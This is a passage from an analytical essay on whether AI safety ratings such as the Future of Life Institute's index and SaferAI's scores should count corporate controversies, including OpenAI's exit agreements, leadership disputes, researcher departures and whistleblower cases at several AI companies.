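|---|---|
| Track record improves from C− to C+ | 0.025 |
| Track record improves from F to A | 0.17 |
| OpenAI's whole governance grade improves from C to A | about 0.3 |
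| Gap between OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) | 0.27 |
| Gap between Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28) | 0.38 |

If OpenAI's track record had gone from the worst possible to excellent, its score would have risen from 2.28 to 2.45, still well behind Anthropic's. Even an A for the whole governance domain would have raised it only to about 2.6. The track record alone would close the gap only if OpenAI rose from an F to an A on it and reviewers gave it about 57% of the domain's weight on average.

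Reviewers may well give track record more than a quarter of the weight in the governance grade. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their whistleblowing policies, which the institute rates almost equally. Both are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a company to a public purpose as well as to profit. Yet Anthropic received a B for governance and OpenAI a C. If the companies were level on the other three indicators, their track records would account for the whole difference, which is worth about 0.17 points in the overall score.

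Anthropic's governance structure is probably stronger than OpenAI's, though. An independent trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose a growing share of its directors, while OpenAI's restructuring into its present form had attracted criticism, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its December 2025 edition. This structural difference probably explains some of the one-letter gap between their governance grades. OpenAI's track record may therefore have had a noticeable effect on its score, but the published grades do not show that it did.

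The effect on the letter grade can be larger than these sums suggest. The July 2026 report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table of results but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C fits the rest of the table better, because the institute seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ although it is closer to the 2.7 needed for a B−. If so, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and raising its track record from C− to C+ would have been enough, given equal weights. An old dispute over employment contracts could therefore change a company's letter grade, even though it couldn't move the company past a rival. Comparing the numerical scores avoids this problem.

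Governance as a whole had more influence on the ranking a year earlier. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 3.7 in the domain and OpenAI 1.7. That difference contributed 0.33 points to Anthropic's overall lead of 0.54, more than the other five domains together. The track record itself counted for less, however, because the domain had five indicators, each worth a thirtieth of the total if weighted equally. The extra indicator was lobbying on AI regulation. Reviewers said they treated it as a significant factor, and they lowered OpenAI's grade for opposing safety laws. Much of Anthropic's advantage in governance could have come from lobbying and company structure rather than the exit agreements.

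### Departures that count in two domains

These sums assume that an episode affects only the governance grade. But in July 2025, reviewers also considered the departures from OpenAI in the existential safety domain, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's grade in that domain had fallen to an F. One reviewer wrote that the company had lost most of its researchers in the field. Reviewers took the high turnover and the unmet commitments to the Superalignment team as signs that OpenAI's priorities had changed.

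If the governance indicators have equal weight, a full letter grade in existential safety changes the overall score as much as moving from F to A on the track record. The departures could therefore have lowered OpenAI's overall score more through existential safety than through governance, where the institute listed them by name. The F was also close to a D−, which begins at 0.7, as OpenAI scored 0.67.

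Counting the same departures in two grades can be reasonable. A researcher's account of why they left may show whether staff could raise concerns, and their absence leaves the company with fewer people to do safety research, whatever their reason for leaving. But if a reviewer concludes from the departures that OpenAI cares less about safety, and lowers both grades for that reason, the reviewer counts one inference twice. The institute does not publish enough detail to show which of these happened.

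The departures seem to have mattered less in the existential safety domain by July 2026. OpenAI's grade had risen to a D+, the same as Anthropic's, and the institute's summary of the reviewers' comments on the domain did not mention people leaving.

### SaferAI's score for speaking up

In 2025 SaferAI rated companies separately on whether they had "a strong speak-up culture", meaning that staff could report problems without fear of punishment. The Future of Life Institute published the scores for five companies. Speak-up culture made up a third of the culture score, which also covered the example set by leaders and the company's general attitude to risk. The culture score made up a tenth of the risk governance score.

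| Company | Speak-up culture | Culture | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 63% | 48% |
| xAI | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 1% | 12% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 3% | 15% |

The differences in the first column are large but hardly affect the overall scores. Risk governance was a quarter of SaferAI's total, so speak-up culture made up 1/3 × 10% × 25%, or about 0.8%. That is a fifth of the track record's share of the AI Safety Index when the governance indicators have equal weight. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic's 90%, its overall SaferAI score would have risen by about 0.7 percentage points and its risk governance score by about three, to 41%, still below Anthropic's.

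The institute did not explain these scores and referred readers to SaferAI's website for further analysis. The pattern fits two explanations. The first is that SaferAI considered companies' past behaviour. OpenAI had its exit agreements, and the institute's reviewers criticised Google DeepMind and Meta for past retaliation against employees who raised concerns. All three scored close to zero. xAI, which had no comparable incidents on the institute's list, scored 75%.

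The other explanation is that SaferAI was scoring written promises. xAI's framework refers to whistleblower protections for staff who report imminent public safety threats to government agencies. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that the institute reviewed in 2026 has no provisions on internal reporting or retaliation. If so, xAI's 75% would not be evidence that its staff felt free to speak.

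OpenAI's 1% is hard to explain by documents alone, because OpenAI was then the only one of these companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The number is also unusual, since every other score for a single criterion under risk governance is 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. It doesn't look like a misprint for 10%, because a speak-up score of 10% would have given OpenAI a culture score of 15% instead of 12%. The exit agreements are the most likely reason for the low score, but that is a guess.

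In SaferAI's later study, Stelling and colleagues remove the ambiguity by scoring only the text of safety frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had used all publicly available documents. The researchers give three reasons for the change. A framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts, which could favour the larger ones. Finally, the level of detail in model cards varies even between models from the same company.

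Anthropic, for example, described a form of open-ended testing in a 2022 paper. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still follows it.

These are good reasons not to give a company credit for scattered documents, but they are less persuasive as reasons to ignore evidence of misconduct. A leaked contract that departing staff had to sign is better evidence of how a company treats them than a general promise in a framework. But the rule excludes news reports along with research papers, so OpenAI's exit agreements cannot lower its score in the later study.

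Governance still counts for a quarter of the total in that study. It covers culture as well as formal arrangements such as risk officers, audits and board committees. Only Anthropic documents a position similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% for involving internal auditors.

An episode such as the exit-agreement scandal could still affect this kind of rating if a company changed its framework in response. In its current framework, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns. A rater who reads only frameworks can give credit for that promise but can't account for whether the company keeps it.

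OpenAI's risk governance score did not improve under the narrower evidence rule. It fell from 38% in the scores published in July 2025 to 35% in the later study, while Anthropic's rose from 48% to 49%. Some frameworks changed between the two assessments, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the new rule. They do suggest that OpenAI's governance score depended mostly on its formal arrangements, as expected given the very small weight of speak-up culture.

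### Listing the episodes without a score

AI Lab Watch keeps its list of integrity incidents separate from its scorecard. Stein-Perlman originally wanted the page to evaluate and compare the companies too, but had little confidence in such overall judgments, especially those that could be clearly justified to readers, so the plan failed. Stein-Perlman also warned against reading much into the length of a company's section, partly because some companies' incidents are easier to hear about than others'.

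A list like this lets readers examine each case, and nobody has to decide how many points a broken promise is worth. But people who want a quick comparison may simply count the entries. The Future of Life Institute handles the same difficulty by averaging several experts' judgments. This reduces the influence of any one reviewer's unusual opinion but hides how much each incident counted. AI Lab Watch's page, by contrast, makes clear that the incidents contribute nothing to a score.

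### Ratings that leave the episodes out

Some ratings exclude these episodes because they measure something narrower than a company's approach to safety. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, is part of an index of how much AI developers disclose about their models. OpenAI earned a point for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. The index gives points for information about models and the data behind them, so it has no obvious place to record an exit agreement that staff could not even acknowledge, although such an agreement is a failure of openness in the ordinary sense.

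Another study scored companies on whether they had kept the voluntary AI commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments covered matters such as testing and security. None concerned exit agreements or the dismissal of executives, so a company could not lose points for either. Neither rating tries to measure model risk as a whole, and the omission of these episodes does not show that the ratings' designers thought such conduct irrelevant to that risk.

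## The case for counting them

Supporters of counting these episodes in a safety grade include the Future of Life Institute, several former OpenAI employees and groups that support whistleblowers. They make four arguments, often without separating them. First, outsiders can't see most safety decisions, so they have to judge the people and rules behind them. Second, staff are often the first to notice danger, so a company that silences them removes a safeguard. Third, voluntary promises are only as reliable as the people making them are honest. Fourth, a company that breaks its word for money or control in one matter may do so in another. These arguments need different amounts of evidence, and they don't all apply to the same episodes.

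### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

An AI company decides in private how hard to look for dangerous abilities, how seriously to take a worrying result, and when its own staff may start using a new model. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, said that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, and that they had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

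The law has since narrowed the gap a little. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous channel for raising such concerns inside the company. But raters still see little of what companies do internally. The Future of Life Institute considers protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft critical, yet it can't score companies' spending on this because they rarely disclose it. The institute also found that only OpenAI had explained the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a new model. The outside testers had finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely for some time.

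A rater who can't observe a decision can still ask who makes it and who can block it. OpenAI's safety framework lets its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. The institute couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, could halt a deployment. Much therefore depends on a few executives and what they tell the people who are supposed to oversee them. On this view, Altman's dismissal belongs in a safety rating because the directors overseeing him said they couldn't rely on what he told them.

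The argument is stronger for rules than for people. A rater can learn from a company's legal documents whether its board has the power to stop a launch, without predicting anything. But to judge a chief executive's candour, the rater has to generalise from a few episodes, which may be uninformative even if there is no better evidence.

### Silenced staff as a missing safeguard

Employees can reveal some of what outsiders would otherwise miss. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a routine test shows that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. The company may not have broken any law, and only the people who ran the test know the real results.

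The Future of Life Institute calls strong whistleblowing policies "a critical last mile of defense when internal safeguards fail". If that is right, a contract that forbids safety warnings is a defect as soon as it is signed. Similarly, a hygiene inspector could mark down a restaurant for making its cooks promise never to mention the refrigerator's temperature, even if the refrigerator was cold. The inspector wouldn't need statistics on how often such restaurants cause food poisoning.

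OpenAI's non-disparagement clause fits this description. Bullock and Arnold point out that it would have barred former staff from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. They add that such a clause can keep people quiet even if a court would not enforce it, since few people want to be sued.

Even if departing OpenAI staff were still free to warn the company itself, a ban on outside criticism removes a safeguard when people tend to need it. *A Right to Warn* complained that its signatories could take their concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who report risks, has collected cases from AI and other technology companies. AIWI found that in most of them, staff raised the concern internally first, and they usually went outside only after that had failed.

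The letter accepts that companies may keep trade secrets confidential, and that staff should first raise concerns through an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body if an adequate channel exists.

This argument also weakens once the clause is gone. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from it in May 2024. A rater who relied on this argument alone would have lowered the company's score while the clause was in force, if they knew about it, and then restored most of the lost points. Some former staff may still be afraid to speak, but the rater would need evidence of that. The argument also doesn't cover the departures of safety researchers, because warnings such as Jan Leike's became public.

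### Written policies and the treatment of staff

A critic might say that raters can assess all this by scoring companies' whistleblowing policies, without examining past scandals. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, prohibits retaliation, provides an anonymous reporting line and lets staff go to government authorities without telling the company.

The Future of Life Institute argues that whistleblowing policies "can look impressive on paper" and still fail if employees fear retaliation or doubt that anyone will act. It asks whether "raising concerns feels like following protocol rather than betraying the company". Its July 2026 index gives some support to this distinction between policy and practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 out of 10 for their written provisions against retaliation, but the reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta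 had track records inconsistent with their policies.

Google is a weaker example than it looks. Its policy scored almost the same as Anthropic's and its governance grade was much lower, but a tribunal judge dismissed a sales employee's whistleblowing claim against it. An AI engineer claims that Google fired him for protesting against its military work, which Google disputes. A complaint shows that an employee felt badly treated, but a rater needs more evidence to conclude that the company ignored its own policy.

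Raters can also learn more from a policy's details than from its average score. Meta's policy, for example, has no exception for safety reports, which fits with the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams. OpenAI scored 0 for protecting staff who report risks to outside AI safety bodies. A few months later it dismissed Tomek Korbak, by his account over how he communicated with METR. The outside authorities that OpenAI's policy gives as examples are all public bodies, unlike METR.

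The policies alone, though, don't show how companies apply them. All nine companies in the index scored 0 for measuring whether their systems work, for example by tracking retaliation and whether the people who made reports were satisfied. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, says that in practice managers may ignore the procedure or retaliate informally, and investigators may lack the resources to follow up. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Policies also wouldn't show whether a company sows division among its critics. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics this way, Fortune (2024) reported.

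AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and supported the institute's research on policy quality, so the two organisations aren't independent sources. Their strongest example is from 2024, when OpenAI's whistleblower policy promised protections that the company's contracts allegedly undercut. If the complaint to the SEC was accurate, a rater who read only the policy would have overestimated those protections.

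Records of how staff were treated can also have gaps. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an AI company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI has not named the company, so raters cannot count the letter against it.

### Promises and the honesty behind them

Nobody can force an AI company to keep most of its safety promises, so a rater who gives credit for a promise is trusting the people who made it. SB 53 can penalise a developer for violating its own safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework, and four of the leading developers have already weakened their pledges to pause.

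OpenAI's critics apply this reasoning to its legal structure. *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documented concerns from the watchdog groups the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compares the company's old promises with its later plans. In 2019 OpenAI limited investors' profits to 100 times what they put in, and said it was committed "legally and personally" to its mission. By 2025 it was planning to remove the limit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* complains that safeguards Altman described to Congress as important in 2023 became obstacles in 2024.

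OpenAI said that its nonprofit wasn't "going anywhere" and that its mission would remain the same. In May 2025 it gave up a plan to make the business independent of the nonprofit. A company can also break a promise it made sincerely. *The OpenAI Files* reports that investors had made their funding conditional on the changes, so the broken promises may reflect OpenAI's need for money more than its honesty in 2019.

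Anthropic has the best governance grade in the index and no reported retaliation against staff, yet it retreated from its pause pledge, and one reviewer wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Dishonesty leaves a company's promises worth little, but even an honest company may drop a promise that becomes hard to keep.

Counting dishonesty in this way needs less new prediction than it might seem, because a rater who gives a company credit for a promise is already predicting that the company will keep it. If the company's leaders have misled people about other commitments, the rater has less reason to give that credit, and it would be natural to discount it. If a rater halved the credit for commitments, a company with a framework score of 30% would lose 15 percentage points, one with 10% would lose five, and one that had promised nothing would lose nothing.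 The rater could apply the same discount to test results that only the company has seen, since the Future of Life Institute has to take those on trust too. But the rater would still have to guess how large the discount should be.

### From one kind of conduct to another

The broadest argument is that a controversy is evidence of character. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, made this argument in a court declaration supporting a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit. Altman had told staff at a company meeting that he didn't know about the equity clause, and Vox then published documents with his signature. Markov concluded that Altman had lied about the exit agreements and was therefore "very likely lying to employees about a number of other important topics", according to Futurism. One of those topics was whether OpenAI meant to keep its charter,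 which promises to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Markov came to see the charter as a "smoke screen".

Markov works for a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions, so she did not decide whether he was right.

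Both steps of Markov's reasoning are open to doubt. Altman may have signed without reading the clause. Even if he lied about it, someone who lies about contracts may still be truthful about safety tests.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the second step requires. Suppose that 30% of AI companies would mislead outsiders about a safety test, and that these companies are twice as likely as the others to mislead their staff about contracts. A rater who learns that a company misled its staff should raise their estimate of the chance that it would also mislead outsiders from 30% to 46%. If both groups were equally likely to mislead their staff, the estimate should stay at 30%, however badly the company had behaved. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires comparisons between companies, including evidence from older industries, and can't be done by studying OpenAI alone.

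*The OpenAI Files* argues that the standard for people leading such work should be "unusually high" and that leaders "should be carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest". This standard would lower the burden of proof, because serious doubt about a leader's honesty would be reason enough for concern. Two people who had worked closely with Altman had such doubts. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, quotes Mira Murati telling staff in 2023, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Ilya Sutskever said that Altman should not be the one with "the finger on the button".

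A board can reasonably apply a high standard when it chooses a chief executive. A rater who compares companies would have to vet all their leaders equally thoroughly, and *The OpenAI Files* covers only one company. *The OpenAI Files* says it received no support from OpenAI's competitors, and much of its material had already appeared in the press, but the project set out to collect concerns. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), lists threats to employees' equity beside failures to keep safety commitments, but listing them together doesn't show that they have the same cause.

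Evidence from the 2026 trial has a similar weakness. Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people, according to The Standard's *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Asked whether Altman was honest, Murati paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." But a lawyer chose these comments to discredit Altman, and several of the witnesses were describing the same events. Joshua Achiam testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Bret Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. In December 2023, Helen Toner said Altman's dismissal had been about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported, but she later accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

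The later accusation, that directors were misled about safety processes, would support the inference much better than the exit agreements do, because misleading directors in this way is very close to misleading outsiders about a safety test. A harsh contract could come from lawyers who never deal with models and who face different pressures from the people who decide on a launch. A company that is harsh with departing staff may still test its models carefully, if only because a disaster would ruin it.

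The exit agreements are more informative than an ordinary employment dispute because OpenAI kept them secret for years and changed them only after they leaked. They show how the company behaved when it expected nobody outside to find out, and it makes many of its safety decisions under the same conditions. Since OpenAI has now withdrawn the clause, a rater who still takes marks off for it has to rely mainly on what it suggests about those decisions.

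## The case for leaving them out

Some raters would grade only what bears directly on model risk, because they would not accept that harsh treatment of staff shows how a company will handle dangerous models. The companies did not argue for this in the replies that The American Bazaar quoted after the December 2025 index, though they could be expected to. Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating "on safety and governance", and xAI wrote "Legacy media lies". This section therefore reconstructs the case from the choices of narrower raters such as Gray Swan, limitations that the Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its own method, and general principles of measurement.

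### Safety and general virtue

A score is less useful when it reflects something other than what it is meant to measure. Designers of educational tests call this construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if a mathematics exam uses difficult prose, pupils can lose marks for weak reading rather than weak mathematics.

Employment disputes could distort a safety grade. Suppose one company tests its models thoroughly but treats its sales staff badly, while another tests carelessly but treats its staff well. If both receive a C, a regulator can't tell from the grade which company's models are more dangerous. The bad employer may deserve criticism, but a rater can publish that separately.

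The July 2026 AI Safety Index includes a case that fits this objection well. In August 2021 an Alibaba employee surnamed Zhou published an 8,000-word account accusing her manager and a client of sexually assaulting her on a work trip (Fortune, 2021). Alibaba fired the manager. It also fired ten workers after an internal investigation into leaks about the case (Liu, 2021), and in November it dismissed Zhou for "spreading false information". Prosecutors dropped the case against the manager, who received 15 days of administrative detention (Fortune, 2021). A court later jailed the client for 18 months (Zhang, *Client who molested Alibaba worker jailed for 18 months in China*).

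These events are not direct evidence of how dangerous Alibaba's models are. The client came from a supermarket company, and the dinner took place more than a year before Alibaba released its first Qwen language model. But the Future of Life Institute listed the case under Alibaba Cloud, and its reviewers cited "retaliation against [a] sexual assault whistleblower" as inconsistent with the company's policy.

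Google's entry includes a similar case. In August 2022, Victoria Woodall, who held a senior sales job at Google UK, passed on a client's complaint that a Google manager had made explicit sexual comments at a business lunch. Google investigated and dismissed the manager for gross misconduct. Woodall later claimed that her own line manager had retaliated by reassigning a successful account and lowering her performance rating. Google then made her redundant, along with about 25 others in the division, including her line manager.

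A London tribunal dismissed all of Woodall's claims against Google. It accepted that her report counted as whistleblowing, but found she had not proved that it caused Google's later treatment of her. Google produced documents showing that it had planned some of the decisions before she spoke up, according to VinciWorks' *Woodall v Google* (2026).

This case does not show how Google DeepMind tests or releases models either. If anything, it is mildly reassuring about Google's reporting system, since the company acted on the original complaint. The institute's entry mentions that the claims were dismissed, but its reviewers still counted "retaliation complaints" against Google DeepMind, without saying which ones they meant.

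### Whether retaliation elsewhere silences safety staff

Supporters of counting these cases can reply that fear spreads between departments. An engineer who sees a colleague punished for reporting harassment may expect the same treatment for reporting a failed safety test. WhistleblowersUK's *Google UK whistleblower case exposes systemic failures in worker protections* (2026) offers some support for this. The group, which backed Woodall, said other women in large technology companies had contacted it about her case and were now "even more afraid to speak out".

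This reply is strongest when a company punishes people for passing on information. The ten workers whom Alibaba fired had spread a colleague's allegation, and other employees could learn from this not to share bad news of any kind. Alibaba later set up a hotline, but it was for sexual harassment complaints, so it would not obviously help an engineer worried about a model. But the dismissals are five years old, and many of the people who now build Alibaba's models probably joined later.

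The reply is weaker in Woodall's case. The women who contacted WhistleblowersUK may well be afraid, and such fear could also deter people from reporting safety problems. But the fear may come from the difficulty of winning in court as much as from anything Google did. A rater who deducted marks for it would be penalising Google over an accusation that the company had defeated.

But the tribunal's decision does not prove that Google behaved well. WhistleblowersUK says that fewer than 3% of whistleblowing claims succeed at a hearing. Suppose 100 people bring claims, half of them justified, and three win, all with justified claims. Then 47 of the 97 dismissed claims are justified, so learning only that a tribunal dismissed a claim should lower a rater's estimate of the chance that it was justified from 50% to about 48%. Woodall's case provides more evidence than the result alone, because the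 tribunal examined Google's records and gave reasons. The 3% figure also comes from a campaigning group and excludes claims that companies settle before a hearing, which probably include many of the strongest.

The deterrence argument therefore justifies counting contracts that silence a whole workforce and punishments that people working on AI are likely to hear about, but it does not make every personnel dispute evidence about safety. The engineers who test models may never hear about a sales employee's disagreement over a performance rating. An anonymous survey of those engineers would measure their fear much more directly than a list of lawsuits from other departments.

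### Disputed facts

Raters also have much less evidence than a court when they judge an employment dispute. For example, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence, and she called its allegation of sexual discrimination against a male colleague "absolutely false", according to Wall Street Journal reporting republished by The Currency.

OpenAI dismissed an employee who opposed the ChatGPT erotica feature, which Altman had publicly defended (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). The company denied that her dismissal had anything to do with issues she had raised, TechSpot reported.

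OpenAI may have told the truth, or it may have used the complaint as a pretext. Both explanations could also be partly right, if managers took a genuine complaint more seriously because she was in their way. The public accounts rely on unnamed sources and short statements from the two sides, which isn't enough to choose between them.

Sources differ even in their basic descriptions of the case. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* calls the executive a safety VP in the headline, then gives her title as vice president of product policy. The Future of Life Institute's summary refers to her "alleged firing", although both sides agree that OpenAI fired her and disagree only about why.

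If OpenAI's account is true, the case has no bearing on how dangerous its models are. If the company punished her for her objections, the case matters more, especially if she had warned about a specific risk, such as children gaining access to the feature. But a rater worried about that risk can test the age checks without deciding why she lost her job.

The institute also left important information out of its account of William Huesman's lawsuit against Google. Huesman was an enterprise sales director at Google Cloud from October 2019 to February 2024, according to HRD's *Google faces lawsuit claiming White exec was blacklisted after reporting intoxicated supervisor*. He sued in November 2025. The institute describes his claim that a supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct, including frequent drunkenness at work. It doesn't mention that he is suing for race discrimination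 and says Google forced him out because he is White, as HR Dive reported.

The institute also wrote that Google hadn't responded to a request for comment. One of its sources, Bloomberg Law's *Google Executive Sues After Resigning, Alleges Anti-White Bias* (2025), said only that Google didn't respond immediately. Google later told HR Dive that the allegations were "wildly misleading and unfounded". A reviewer relying on the institute's entry would have seen neither the main claim nor the company's denial. Even if Huesman proved everything he alleges, the case would be about discrimination in a sales team, not about how Google DeepMind handles dangerous models.

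Courts can resolve some of these disputes, but often too late for a rater. In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms V Woodall v Google UK Ltd* (2026), Woodall brought her claims in 2023 and 2024, and the decision appeared on 10 March 2026. The institute gives evidence double weight only for its first 24 months, so a dispute can affect a grade most while the facts are still unknown, then lose half its weight at about the time a court settles them.

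Other disputes never get a full public hearing. Meta took its case against Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration, which is usually private. The ruling bars her from promoting her memoir, and her lawyer says he can't promote it either. A rater who ignored every dispute with missing facts would reward companies for keeping those facts hidden.

Evidence outside employment disputes can be uncertain too. The institute's reviewers considered lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, and companies may contest those claims. But outsiders can at least test how a chatbot responds to a person in distress, while there is no similar way to check whether a company that dismissed an employee would have made the same decision about a less troublesome one.

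When an allegation is unproven, raters have good reason to wait for findings or give it very little weight. That reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI's exit agreements, because reporters published the documents and the company withdrew the terms.

### One failing under several headings

The AI Safety Index covers whistleblowing in three of its four governance indicators and again in the culture part of its safety frameworks domain. That part lists protections against retaliation and Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses. The Index also uses both in scoring the quality of whistleblowing policies.

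A company can lose marks more than once for not disclosing its policy. The institute scores how much of the policy is public, then gives zero for quality on any point where it has no information. Sixteen of its 35 survey questions were also about whistleblowing, and it counts taking part in the survey as a separate indicator under information sharing. A company with a good but unpublished policy that ignores the survey could do badly on all three measures, and its zero for quality would look the same as that of a company with no policy.

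Good conduct can also count more than once. The institute lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 in the company's whistleblowing track record because the law protects whistleblowers. Reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for its policy engagement in another domain, which covers companies' positions on safety laws.

Some of this repetition hardly affects the result. Culture is one of six headings under a single indicator in the safety frameworks domain, so with equal weights it would make up less than 1% of the overall score. The repetition also mostly concerns written policies. The institute lists the Alibaba, Google and Beiermeister cases under the track-record indicator but not under safety frameworks.

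Double counting is more likely when an episode has several consequences, as with the departures that reviewers considered in two domains in 2025. A rater can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which domain covers each consequence. Leaving the episode out altogether would also remove information that the rater had counted only once.

### Rewards for having fewer critics

A deduction for controversies can also give companies bad incentives. Max Tegmark has described the Future of Life Institute's index as a way to encourage a "race to the top" on safety. Companies that want a better grade have reason to look for the easiest way to get one, and some ways of avoiding controversy would make them less safe.

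A company can avoid some controversies by hiring fewer outspoken researchers. Suppose that 5% of safety researchers at every company resign in public protest each year. A company with 100 of them would have five such resignations a year, a company with ten would have one every two years, and a company with none would have none. A rater who counted resignations against companies would rank the three in reverse order of how much safety research they do.

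xAI's entry in the July 2026 index shows how this can happen. It lists no resignations over safety. Its only incident is a leak about a project that asked staff to record their faces and conversations to train the chatbot Grok. But the institute also reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and a company without such a team has few safety researchers who could resign.

Signs of a good reporting culture can be equally hard to interpret. In the institute's description of best practice, a company has few public leaks because it deals with problems internally. But a company might also have few leaks because its staff are terrified. Reviewers held "employee dissent over military contracts" against Google DeepMind, but open dissent could mean that its employees felt safe enough to object. A company whose staff never protested would look better on this point, whether they were content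 or afraid.

The effect on hiring is probably small. A company that got rid of its safety researchers would lose credit for technical research and model testing, which together matter more to the overall grade than the track-record indicator. Reviewers can also compare resignations with the size of the team. The institute already asks about safety teams in its survey, and Z.ai answered that its safety centre has at least ten technical staff.

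Counting employment disputes in safety ratings gives companies another reason to hide them. A company can pay a former employee to settle a claim in secret, and raters may never learn of the dispute. The secret settlement would not lower the company's marks for research or testing. Leaving employment disputes out of the ratings would remove this incentive, though companies would still want to hide disputes to protect their reputations.

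The incentive argument applies more strongly to some episodes than to others. A company that hires independent-minded safety researchers takes on some risk of public resignations, and raters shouldn't discourage it from hiring them. But a company can avoid losing marks for a contract like OpenAI's exit agreement by not asking anyone to sign one, and that would leave its staff freer to report danger.

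## The case for counting only episodes that affect safety decisions

Under the intermediate view, a rater counts only controversies that affect safety decisions. That includes the contract that stopped OpenAI's former staff from warning the public, which a rater who counts no controversies has to ignore, but not a sales manager's failed tribunal claim, for which a rater who counts every controversy may mark Google down. There are two versions of this view.

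In one version, an episode can lower a company's safety grade only if it has a link to safety. Episodes that qualify count in the same grade as tests and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute already has part of this rule, since it defines its track-record indicator in terms of "safety-relevant concerns", though it doesn't apply the definition strictly.

In the other version, the rater publishes separate grades for governance and model risk and never averages them. A company with strong safeguards and a bad record with its staff might get a B for model risk and a D for governance, which would give readers more information than a single C.

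Separating the scores would have made little difference at the top of the July 2026 index, where the top three companies would have kept their order. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, so the scores without governance can only be estimated as ranges, which assume that it rounds letter grades down. Anthropic's score would have fallen from 2.66 to between 2.53 and 2.59. OpenAI's would have stayed at 2.28 or risen to as much as 2.34, and Google DeepMind's would have been between 2.01 and 2.07.

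### Four questions

A rater can check for a safety link by asking four questions about an episode:

1. Did it restrict information about risk?
2. Did it weaken a person or body with authority over safety?
3. Did it break a safety commitment?
4. Did it involve misleading those who oversee safety?

One well-supported yes is enough. The people who oversee safety include directors, internal review groups, outside evaluators and regulators. A safety commitment has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether the company kept it.

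| Episode | Restricted risk information? | Weakened a safety authority? | Broke a safety commitment? | Misled safety overseers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes | No | None known | None known | Count |
| OpenAI's board crisis | Unclear | Arguable | Disputed | Alleged under oath | Judge each act separately |
| Resignation with stated safety reasons | If the person's account shows it | If the person held such authority and nobody replaced it | If the account identifies one | If the account shows it | Count what the rater can confirm |
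| Unexplained resignation | No evidence | Only if the role disappears or loses power | No evidence | No evidence | Usually leave out |
| Pay or harassment dispute | Only if a settlement bars safety reports | No | No | No | Usually leave out |

The exit agreements easily pass the test because OpenAI's ban on criticism covered criticism about safety. The first question is about effect, so a rater doesn't need to show that OpenAI meant to hide a danger.

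Jan Leike's departure shows why the stated reasons matter. His first announcement was two words long and gave no reason, so a rater had nothing to score. A rater could check his later complaint about computing power against what OpenAI had promised his team. If the complaint holds up, the rater would take off marks for the broken promise. Taking off more because Leike resigned over it would count the same failing twice.

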